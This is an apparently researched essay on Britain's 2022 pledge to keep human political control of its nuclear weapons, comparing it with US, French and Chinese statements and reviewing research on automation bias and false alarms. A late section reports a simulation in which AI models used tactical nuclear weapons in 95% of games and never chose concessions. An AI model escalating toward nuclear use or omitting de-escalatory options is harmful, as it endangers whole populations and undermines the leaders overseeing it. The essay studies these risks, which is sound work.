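# The UK pledge to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons

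## What Britain promised in 2022, and the command system it applies to

In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised that, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", "human political control ...". The promise is a single sentence in a document of nearly seventy pages that deals mostly with data, skills and procurement. It appears in section 5.3.1, on deterrence, and is followed by an appeal to other governments: "We strongly encourage other nuclear states to make a similar commitment." The executive summary repeats the promise but not the appeal. That summer Britain, France and the US made a similar commitment in a working paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and British ministers have restated the promise since.

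Specialists call a statement like this declaratory policy, meaning what a state says publicly about how it will hold or use its weapons, without a treaty or inspections behind it. Much of Britain's declaratory policy on nuclear weapons is intentionally vague. In *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), a guide written mainly for parliamentarians, the UK government says it would consider using them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies, and that it maintains "deliberate ambiguity" about when, how and at what scale. The 2022 promise is about who decides. Ambiguity about that would arguably do little for Britain, since doubts about whether anyone is in charge of a deterrent don't make it more effective.

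### From the Prime Minister to the submarine

Britain deploys its nuclear weapons only on submarines. Four Vanguard-class submarines, based on the Clyde, carry American-built Trident missiles with British-designed warheads, and the Royal Navy has kept one missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969. Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of the weapons. According to the UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet*, this applies even when they form part of a NATO response.

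Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) links the Prime Minister to the missiles. It consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, inform leaders, and authorise and transmit nuclear orders. Most of the detail is secret. One of the fuller public accounts is *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), written by a retired rear admiral who was the ministry's senior policy officer for the system. He used only information that was already public.

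By Gower's account, a launch would begin with a briefing at which a small group of ministers and officials advises the Prime Minister. The armed forces have no formal part in the decision beyond advising whether an option would work. Each package of targets has its own designator, which the submarine's weapon system recognises. Once the Prime Minister has chosen, staff draft a firing message containing the relevant designators, the date and time of launch, and any constraints. The Prime Minister authenticates the message at one of several secure sites in and around London, mainly a bunker deep under the ministry's building in Whitehall. From then on, two authorised operators handle it at every stage. The encoded message goes out along several communication paths, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on Britain. On board, two officers other than the commander authenticate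 and decode it, using two separate sets of cryptographic material that match those their counterparts used in the Prime Minister's presence. The submarine then moves to a launch position and waits for the ordered time.

Accounts differ on whether the "two-man rule" includes the Prime Minister. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the Prime Minister and a senior deputy are both involved in transmitting the order, whereas Gower says the rule applies only after the Prime Minister has passed on the message.

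Control ends at launch because nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile in flight. Officials in London also could not be certain that a message cancelling the strike had arrived, because a submarine on patrol stays silent. They would therefore advise a Prime Minister who had doubts to delay the order until the last safe moment.

The system gives a Prime Minister time to decide. The missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and in peacetime are at several days' notice to fire, though the Prime Minister can shorten that in a crisis. A hidden submarine can also survive an attack on Britain and retaliate afterwards. Britain therefore has less reason to use machines to speed up a decision than a country with missiles in known silos, and it probably gave up little by making the 2022 promise.

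### The wording

The phrase "regardless of any use of AI" allows the ministry to use AI in its strategic systems as long as humans keep political control of the nuclear weapons. The ministry did not define "strategic systems", but the most natural reading covers the submarines and missiles, together with the systems that provide warning, command and support. Its definition of AI is just as wide, covering any technology that lets machines do work normally requiring human or biological intelligence. Software could therefore sort early-warning data, model an adversary's next move or rank the options in a Prime Minister's briefing without breaking the promise, but letting a machine take the decision would break it.

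"Political" control is narrower than "human" control, because generals and submarine commanders are human but don't hold elected office. Senior officers have used "political control" in this sense. In evidence to a Commons committee, reproduced by the campaign group CND, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy said that the targeting of British weapons was "completely under political control", and Lord West, a former head of the navy, insisted that a politician, not the submarine's commander, would be in the dock over a launch. The word also sets the nuclear promise apart from the rest of the strategy, where the ministry expects the right degree of human oversight to vary with the system, the mission and the context.

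The word "our" limits the promise to British weapons. That limit matters more now than it did in 2022, because Britain is buying at least twelve F-35A jets for NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots would fly them, but any nuclear weapons on board would be American and, in the UK government's words, "would remain under US control", so the promise does not cover those weapons. Closer nuclear cooperation with France has not changed the British chain of command. After the two governments' joint declaration of July 2025, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that still only the Prime Minister could authorise the firing of British weapons, as the UK Defence Journal reported.

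"At all times" covers crisis and war as well as routine patrols. "Maintained" implies that the control already exists, so the ministry was promising to preserve it.

The ministry did not define "control". It may mean only that a Prime Minister must give the order, or it may also require that the Prime Minister understands the situation, has time to think and can reject what the software recommends. The ministry gave no test for distinguishing these meanings and no way for an outsider to check. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it said it was open to new reporting or verification mechanisms for AI in weapons, but it attached none to the nuclear promise. Its appeal to other states is also vague. "Nuclear states" could mean the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises or every state that has nuclear weapons, and "similar" lets each state choose its own wording.

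A definition would have been useful, because the ministry expected AI to change the conditions in which leaders decide. In the same passage it warned that AI could upset deterrence, for example by "encouraging machine-speed escalation". It also thought that AI could lower the risk of miscalculation through more complex modelling and better-informed decisions. If AI improves the evidence available to a Prime Minister, it strengthens their control. If it shortens the time to decide or narrows the options, the Prime Minister may still give the order, and Britain will have kept its promise to the letter, but the Prime Minister will have less real control over the decision. The ministry offered no evidence on which effect would prevail and undertook to study the question.

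### The letter of last resort

The hardest British case arises when the Prime Minister is dead. In a crisis, a Prime Minister may name nuclear deputies, who can take the decision if an attack kills the Prime Minister. But Britain is small enough that a large strike could kill them all and destroy the means of sending an order. Each new Prime Minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines, after a briefing from Cabinet Office staff. Nobody else knows what the letters contain. Forces News lists four instructions the Prime Minister is thought to choose from: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. When the Prime Minister leaves office, the Cabinet Office destroys the letters unread. The premiership last changed hands in July 2026, when Il Post, in *Quattro lettere su cosa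 fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), described writing the letters as one of a new Prime Minister's least known but most important tasks.

A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks indicates that such an attack has probably taken place. It is an open question whether acting on the letter counts as political control "at all times".

There is a respectable case that it is. An elected leader made the choice for these circumstances, and the instruction lapses when that leader loses office. The letter also lets Britain threaten to retaliate even if its government is destroyed, without building an automatic launch system, which is what a promise about AI most obviously rules out.

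The case against counting the letter as political control is that control ordinarily includes being able to change one's mind. A dead Prime Minister cannot do that, and could not have known when writing the letter who would attack, why, or how much of the country would be left. A naval officer also has to judge when to act on it. Two of the four reported instructions weaken political control further. One tells the commander to use his own judgement, which leaves him the whole decision, so control is human but hardly political. The other places the submarine under American command, where it would answer to politicians whom no British voter elected.

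On a strict reading, a Prime Minister could breach the 2022 promise by writing a letter that may never be opened. A more sensible reading is that the ministry was thinking of machines, and meant that any order must come from a political leader, whether on the day or in advance. Even on that reading, a letter telling the commander to use their own judgement may not keep the promise. The promise also would not stop the navy from giving a commander software to help judge whether the British state had fallen, even though every later decision depends on that judgement.

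The letters also bear on whether a crew could physically launch without authorisation from London. In 1995 Lord Kennet asked the government whether Britain's Trident missiles would have permissive action links, the coded locks that the US uses to prevent unauthorised firing. Lord Henley replied that the government did not comment in detail on command and control (Hansard, 1995). Gower writes that, because of the last-resort policy, the system has no such links, physical or electronic, and each submarine must sail with all the information it needs to launch. The UK Defence Journal likewise says that a commander with the crew's support could fire without any transmitted code, and that Britain relies on military discipline to prevent this. The control that the ministry promised to maintain therefore depends on authority and procedure rather than on a lock controlled from London.

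In an exchange beneath Gower's paper, Gower and Robert Forsyth disagreed about how far discipline should bind a commander ordered to fire. Forsyth, a retired officer who served in submarines armed with Polaris, the missile that preceded Trident, recalled that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack. He argued that a commander has a legal duty to judge an order as well as to authenticate it, since obeying a superior does not remove responsibility under international law. Gower called the pact insubordination and said that it had left a gaping hole in British and NATO security. Neither man was writing about AI, but their dispute shows that human control and political control can conflict, a possibility not reflected in the ministry's phrase "human political control". A commander who refuses an order that he believes unlawful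 or mistaken is a human safeguard, quite possibly the last one, but he is also defying political control.

### A policy paper and its missing refresh

No law holds a British government to the promise. The UK Ministry of Defence issued the strategy as a policy paper under Boris Johnson's government. Parliament did not enact it and no other state is party to it, so a later government can change the promise in a new publication or drop it without saying so. Public legislation does not set out the nuclear chain of command in detail. Gower traces the authority to operate the deterrent to a secret directive from the Prime Minister, supported by a secret policy that the Cabinet Office holds. If officials have copied the promise into those documents, it may bind them more tightly than the strategy does, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

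The UK Ministry of Defence promised to refresh the 2022 strategy after two years. The refresh was due in mid-2024, but none seems to have appeared. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a rulebook it describes as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. This guidance is not a new edition of the strategy.

The UK Ministry of Defence has announced a successor, "a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI", in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter to staff dated 10 June 2026. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, signed it with four senior colleagues, including Maddy McTernan, the official in charge of the nuclear programme. They also promised an assessment of how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. The letter is mostly about speed and the danger of adopting AI more slowly than Britain's adversaries, and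 it does not repeat the 2022 promise.

Healey resigned the next day over military spending, Croft (2026) reported in *Defence Secretary John Healey resigns over military spending*. By the end of July Andy Burnham was Prime Minister and had announced £8.4 billion for the deterrent, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode* (2026). In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observed in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on military AI. Yet by early December 2026 the ministry had apparently not published the Strategic Approach. The June letter's silence on who may order a nuclear strike is weak evidence of a change of policy, since the letter was written to urge staff to use AI and there was no particular reason to raise the subject in it. An omission from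 the Strategic Approach, or from the assessment of deterrence, would be much stronger evidence.

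## The American, French and Chinese statements compared, 2022 to 2024

Within weeks of publishing its AI strategy, Britain made a second promise about human control, in different words. It did so jointly with France and the United States in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 for that summer's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, the periodic meeting at which the treaty's members assess it. In paragraph 5(vii), the three governments undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every step critical to "informing and executing" a sovereign decision to use nuclear weapons.

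"Informing" covers everything that shapes a leader's understanding of events, including the satellites and radars that detect a launch, the analysts who judge what it is, and the staff who draw up possible responses. "Executing" covers everything after the decision, from drafting the order to firing the missile. The decision itself falls between the two, and the governments seem to have assumed that a sovereign decision is a human one. By contrast, Britain's June promise is clearest about who decides and vague about everything before and after the decision. The July paper partly fills that gap. Software may sort British early-warning data, but a person must control the sorting if the result is critical to a decision on nuclear use. The governments did not explain what makes an action critical, or how much a person must do to count as involved. That person does not have to be a politician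 and could be a duty officer.

The paper does not mention AI, so its promise applies to a simple timer as much as to a neural network. The promise was also easy to make, because the governments presented it as "consistent with long-standing policy" and so announced no change in how any of them operates.

Two neighbouring paragraphs support it. In 5(v) the governments said they continue to ensure a deliberate process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Nothing in the British strategy comes as close to promising that the leader's control will be real, though the governments set no minimum time. In 5(vi) they said their weapons remain under "persistent positive control", to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. If Gower is right that British submarines have no coded locks, Britain's positive control depends heavily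 on naval discipline.

The joint paper is also France's main commitment on the subject, but nothing in its wording is specific to France. Unlike the American texts, it names no office-holder, and it has no equivalent of the British "political". It uses the phrase "sovereign decisions", which the American and French presidents and the British prime minister can all use.

### The American line

The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published that October, uses nearly the same wording. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". A human is in the loop if a system cannot complete an action unless a person takes part at a set point. This is easier to check than "control", because an engineer can point to the step where the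 person takes part, but it is also easier to satisfy, because even someone who presses a key whenever a screen turns red is in the loop. Unlike the joint paper, the review also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, which means that software may not end a nuclear campaign by itself either.

The sentence closes a passage on unintended escalation, in which the Pentagon said the President would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The Pentagon also said that the US keeps the ability to launch while under attack but does not rely on it. A President who launched under attack would be deciding largely on data from warning sensors, whereas a British Prime Minister can wait because the UK has a submarine hidden at sea. "Informing" is therefore the more important half of the formula for the US.

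In October 2024 President Biden made the formula an instruction to agencies. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued with a national security memorandum, prohibited them from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human in the loop from these actions. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explained that agencies could not obtain a waiver. The prohibition covered only intentional removal, so an agency might still automate one step after another until the human role was a formality.

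Other rules in the framework partly closed this gap. AI counted as "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Software that classified missile warnings would presumably have qualified. Before using a high-impact system, agencies had to test it in realistic conditions, train its operators in how it fails, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Agencies could seek waivers, but none of the other statements discussed here came with comparable rules.

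Congress was less demanding in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the President's nuclear decisions, or the validation of communications from command authorities. Congress set no such condition for the information that reaches the President. It welcomed AI as an opportunity to make early-warning networks more secure, but urged particular care.

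Biden's instruction lasted less than two years. President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. On any natural reading, that guidance includes the framework. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump also ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex, both within 90 days. The annex might restore the nuclear rule, but because it is classified, that would not reassure anyone outside the government.

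The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the old memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single suppliers. The administration's stated reasons did not concern nuclear command. Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. The privacy group EPIC titled its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw more continuity than change because Trump had kept responsibility with a human chain of command, though he doubted that many people would trust this White House to carry out the policy.

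Horowitz's reading is fair for the memorandum as a whole. On nuclear weapons, however, a chain of command can stay intact while software supplies most of the information for decisions, and the prohibition that was removed is the one that covered informing those decisions. Section 1638, the firmest public American commitment but now also one of the narrowest, remains in force because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute.

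Meanwhile the US military is using more AI to inform decisions. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces described AI as "integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The lapsed rule could have applied to this kind of work, though the work does not necessarily include judging missile warnings.

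Congress may yet add to the law, mostly on the launch itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next defence act would ensure that "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons", according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026). Another Senate bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia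 Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

### Seoul and Lima

China had a chance to accept the Western formula in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain. Sixty of the hundred countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action". GZERO's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes, in abridged form, their pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. The three Western nuclear powers appear to have been among the sixty, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Most of the sixty have no nuclear weapons, so for them the pledge only expresses a view on how other states should behave. China did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. GZERO added that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to limit nuclear decisions to humans.

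Two months later President Xi Jinping accepted shorter wording when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A separate sentence dealt with developing military AI prudently. The presidents signed no common text, so what they agreed has to be reconstructed from each side's published account.

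The American and Chinese versions of the nuclear sentence match closely. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in its English readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), that the presidents "stressed" the same need for human control. The readout left out the sentence on military AI, but a ministry spokesperson included it a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), under the heading of common understandings. The omission is therefore probably weak evidence about Chinese policy. In the Chinese-language report that Han and Yang wrote for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear clause is part of the sentence on AI governance. In the English texts it is a separate sentence, and only the surrounding sentences mention AI, so the Chinese-language wording, if anything, ties the principle more closely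 to AI.

Biden and Xi covered less than the sixty states had in Seoul. They left out informing and executing nuclear decisions, and they affirmed a "need" without promising action by either country. Still, NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made the statement before. Liang, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the presidents had "renewed" a commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle, but the readouts don't mention a loop, and there was no earlier joint commitment to renew.

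Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was cautious about what the sentence achieved. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said. When a reporter asked whether China had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing and said only that the presidents had reached no such agreement when they met a year earlier. He also had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

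Sullivan gave more of the background in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be seen to break with Russia by agreeing. Sullivan has an obvious interest in the agreement's reputation and gives only the American side, but his account helps explain why the sentence is so short. A government reluctant to agree to anything would find it easier to accept a principle about the decision to use nuclear weapons than obligations covering its warning and communication systems.

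### The wordings side by side

Governments' approaches to AI in nuclear weapons still centred on keeping a human in the loop, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025). The statements express this idea in quite different ways.

| Statement | Whose weapons | Stage covered | Who must be in control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, June 2022 | British | Deciding; the other stages are unclear | Elected leaders | Ministry policy paper |
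| Three-power paper, July 2022 | British, French and American | Informing and executing; a human decision is assumed | Any human | Conference working paper |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | American | Informing and executing | The President decides; any human in the loop | Pentagon policy document |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Not specified | "All actions" concerning use | Any human | Non-binding text adopted by 60 states |
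| US framework, October 2024 | American | Informing and executing | The President decides; any human in the loop | Instruction to agencies, rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Not specified | Deciding | Any human | Separate national readouts |
| US defence act, section 1638 | American | Executing | The President decides; a human must act | Statement of policy in a statute |

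Four hypothetical systems illustrate what these differences would mean in practice. The wordings agree most on the most extreme system, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and differ most on the kind of software that armed forces have most reason to buy.

If software classified a radar track as an incoming missile and sent that conclusion directly to the leader's staff, the British strategy would not forbid it, because the Prime Minister would still decide how to respond. The Biden–Xi statement would not forbid it either, unless control over a decision includes some control over the facts behind it, which neither government said. Section 1638 does not require a person at this point. The three-power paper and the American posture review would require one, since few actions could be more critical to informing a decision, and the Seoul text suggests the same. None of these three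 documents makes clear what that person must be able to do. An officer could overrule the software with access to the raw radar data, but could do little more than pass on its conclusion without that access.

None of the wordings rules out AI that ranks response options. Under the three-power paper and the posture review, a human would have to take part in the ranking if it were critical to informing the decision, and a short list given to a leader with minutes to choose surely is. An official who reads the list and forwards it might satisfy "in the loop". "Control" seems to require more, such as the ability to restore an option that the software dropped. Under the British and Biden–Xi texts, it may be enough that the leader can say no, but a leader can reject every option on a list without knowing what was left off it. The three powers' promise of time to "consider courses of action" would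 help if the leader used it to ask what had been left out.

The Biden–Xi statement has no clear application to software that relays an authorised order, because the decision has already been made. The British promise is kept as long as the software delivers the Prime Minister's order unaltered. The three-power paper can be read two ways. Transmission is critical to executing a decision, so on a strict reading a person must control each relay. On a looser reading, it is enough that people write the order at one end and authenticate it at the other. The posture review has the same ambiguity. The two-operator procedure that Gower describes would satisfy even the strict reading, although the British strategy does not require it. For the US, Section 1638 is more precise. Software that only routes a message raises little difficulty, but AI that authenticated the message in place of an officer could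 compromise the validation that Congress wanted to protect.

A system that launches by itself if leaders are presumed dead would break the three-power paper twice, because no person would confirm the deaths and no person would fire. The posture review rules it out on the same grounds. So does section 1638 if the system uses AI, though it might not cover a crude arrangement of sensors and timers. Britain's promise excludes such a system on any ordinary reading, but a government determined to build one could argue, as defenders of the letters of last resort do, that an elected leader made the choice in advance. However, a naval officer judges when to act on a letter. In an automatic system a machine makes that judgement, so nobody is in control when the missiles leave. The Biden–Xi statement is more vulnerable to the government's argument because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.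 A leader who switches on such a system has arguably made that decision, and the statement doesn't require human control to last until the launch.

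## Whether a human decision is enough: British scrutiny and the research, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 pledge leaves the decision to use British nuclear weapons with an elected leader. In 2023 a House of Lords committee heard that this might not be enough, because a leader could still base the decision on false information or have too little time to make it.

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee heard from 35 witnesses, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee dealt mainly with conventional weapons but gave one session, in June 2023, to nuclear command. Christopher King, a UN disarmament official, was one of two witnesses that day, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He argued that even where humans control the use of nuclear weapons, they need accurate information and as much time as possible to decide. He also warned that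 an attacker could use AI to trick early-warning systems into reporting a strike that wasn't happening.

The other witness, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, found the ministry's AI strategy more aspirational than operational. He wanted practical guidance on AI in nuclear command, and an explanation of how its use could be reconciled with what he called Britain's "AI-free nuclear pledge". But the pledge doesn't rule out AI, since it holds "regardless of any use of AI". If a specialist who had studied the strategy could describe the pledge as AI-free, other people probably also think it promises more than it does.

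In its December 2023 report, the committee came much closer to Johnson's version, recommending that the government lead international efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of the report, gives some of the reasons: someone could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and users could mistake its statistical correlations for facts. Read literally, the ban would cover software that sorts early-warning data, though the committee may not have meant to go that far. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, accepted in an interview with Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI may feed into political and military decisions, but objected to handing the decisions themselves to AI. His position is more workable, but it leaves most of the problem King raised unresolved.

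Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the recommended ban. Their reply, in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word and added that Britain would promote international dialogue on the strategic risks of AI. They were more direct about autonomous weapons, refusing to adopt a definition because campaigners might use it as the starting point for a treaty that banned systems Britain wanted. A similar worry may explain the nuclear answer, although they did not say so.

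They did agree, with a slight qualification, that people who operate autonomous weapons need enough training to override them. They also described controls for AI-enabled weapons in general before, during and after use, including testing, limits on what a system may do, and later investigation. The public can therefore read more about human control of an autonomous drone than about human control of software that informs a nuclear decision. Secrecy explains much of the difference, but the ministry could publish a principle about checking such software without revealing how the system works.

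Lord West, the former head of the navy, raised the subject again in 2025, asking what work the government was doing on AI in nuclear systems and whether it had commissioned research on high-risk uses. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, the UK Defence Journal reported. Coaker repeated the promise but named no projects and declined to discuss command and control in detail, so his answer did not show how thorough the research was.

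### How software can shape a decision that a person makes

Fear of a machine that launches by itself may have drawn attention away from this problem. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an AI Frontiers commentary from June 2026, argued that researchers and policymakers were fixated on that fear and neglected more realistic threats. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists dangers that can arise even when a human gives the order, including miscalculation by machines and the speed of AI-enabled warfare.

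Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat. One program classifies it as a missile launch. A second combines that finding with troop movements and intercepted messages, and infers that the adversary probably means to attack. A third drafts a short list of responses. Each program treats the previous one's output as fact, so an early error becomes more persuasive at each step. The warning that a decision is needed within minutes may rest on the first program's mistake. The Prime Minister's choice from the list would still satisfy Britain's pledge to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons.

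A person in the middle of this sequence can stop a false alarm from reaching political leaders. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recount that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report the warning to his superiors. Petrov was not a politician and had no authority over the weapons. If a computer had done his job and passed the alarm on, Soviet leaders would still have had full political control of their arsenal, but they would have been deciding whether to retaliate against an attack that had not happened.

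Even a very good warning system can mislead a leader who misunderstands its accuracy. Take an invented example. In any given hour, the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and in an hour without an attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, or a little less than once a year. Over 100 million such hours there would be about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is therefore

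99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

An adviser could truthfully tell the Prime Minister that the warning system catches 99% of attacks, but the Prime Minister, frightened and with ten minutes to act, may mistake this for a 99% chance that the alarm is real.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis has raised that likelihood to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same system means about a 91% chance of attack. Software that assesses an adversary's intentions could therefore make an alarm that is probably false look like a probable attack, without any change to the sensors. This is a strong reason to care about who controls the threat assessment, which the British promise doesn't mention.

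A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. In the original example, an alarm from a second system that was equally accurate but prone to different errors would raise the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 99%. If that system raised no alarm, an attack would be very unlikely. But a second program that analyses the same faulty data adds almost nothing, and neither does an officer who confirms the alarm because the computer raised it.

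### Automation bias

That officer would be showing automation bias, which can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted the warning alone, then told the researchers they had seen other evidence, though there had been none. Asking officers whether they would question a nuclear warning is therefore a poor way to find out.

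Reliable automation can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators of a nuclear warning system that had worked well for years would have little reason to keep checking it.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. So a rule that a human must always be able to overrule the software does not by itself make a decision safer.

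In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had up to ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

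When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of cases and the civilians in about 18%, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told their adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, whereas civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice far more often than they followed bad advice. That last result is harder to interpret, because someone may keep a first answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

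The result is mildly encouraging for armed forces that train their people to use AI, although the study could not show that training caused the difference. It is less encouraging for nuclear command, because the researchers measured these errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture in front of them. A Prime Minister told of incoming missiles has no such picture. The cadets also faced no real danger, and they were training to be officers, whereas the British pledge gives the decision to a politician who may have rehearsed it rarely or never.

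### Machines as players and as threats

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how AI models themselves act in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out strategic attack only three times, and in two of those cases the simulation's random accidents had escalated a lesser choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game that had one.

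AI Frontiers summarised the study as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but that is a share of games, most of which had many turns. The rules also favoured escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. No humans played under the same rules, so the study cannot show that people would have been more restrained. As Payne acknowledges, 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and newer models may behave differently.

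The more realistic danger for Britain is a model used as an adviser, which the study did not test, but two of its findings are still relevant. A model that never considers conceding might leave concessions off a list of options, and the Prime Minister might not notice. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline also suggests that a model that gives cautious advice in a peacetime test could give very different advice when time is short. Tests would have to include severe time pressure to detect this.

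Schwartz and Horowitz asked instead whether a government might gain something by handing the launch to a machine. They surveyed British respondents, including 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. The automated threat could be more frightening because the launch would not depend on a person keeping their nerve.

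| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

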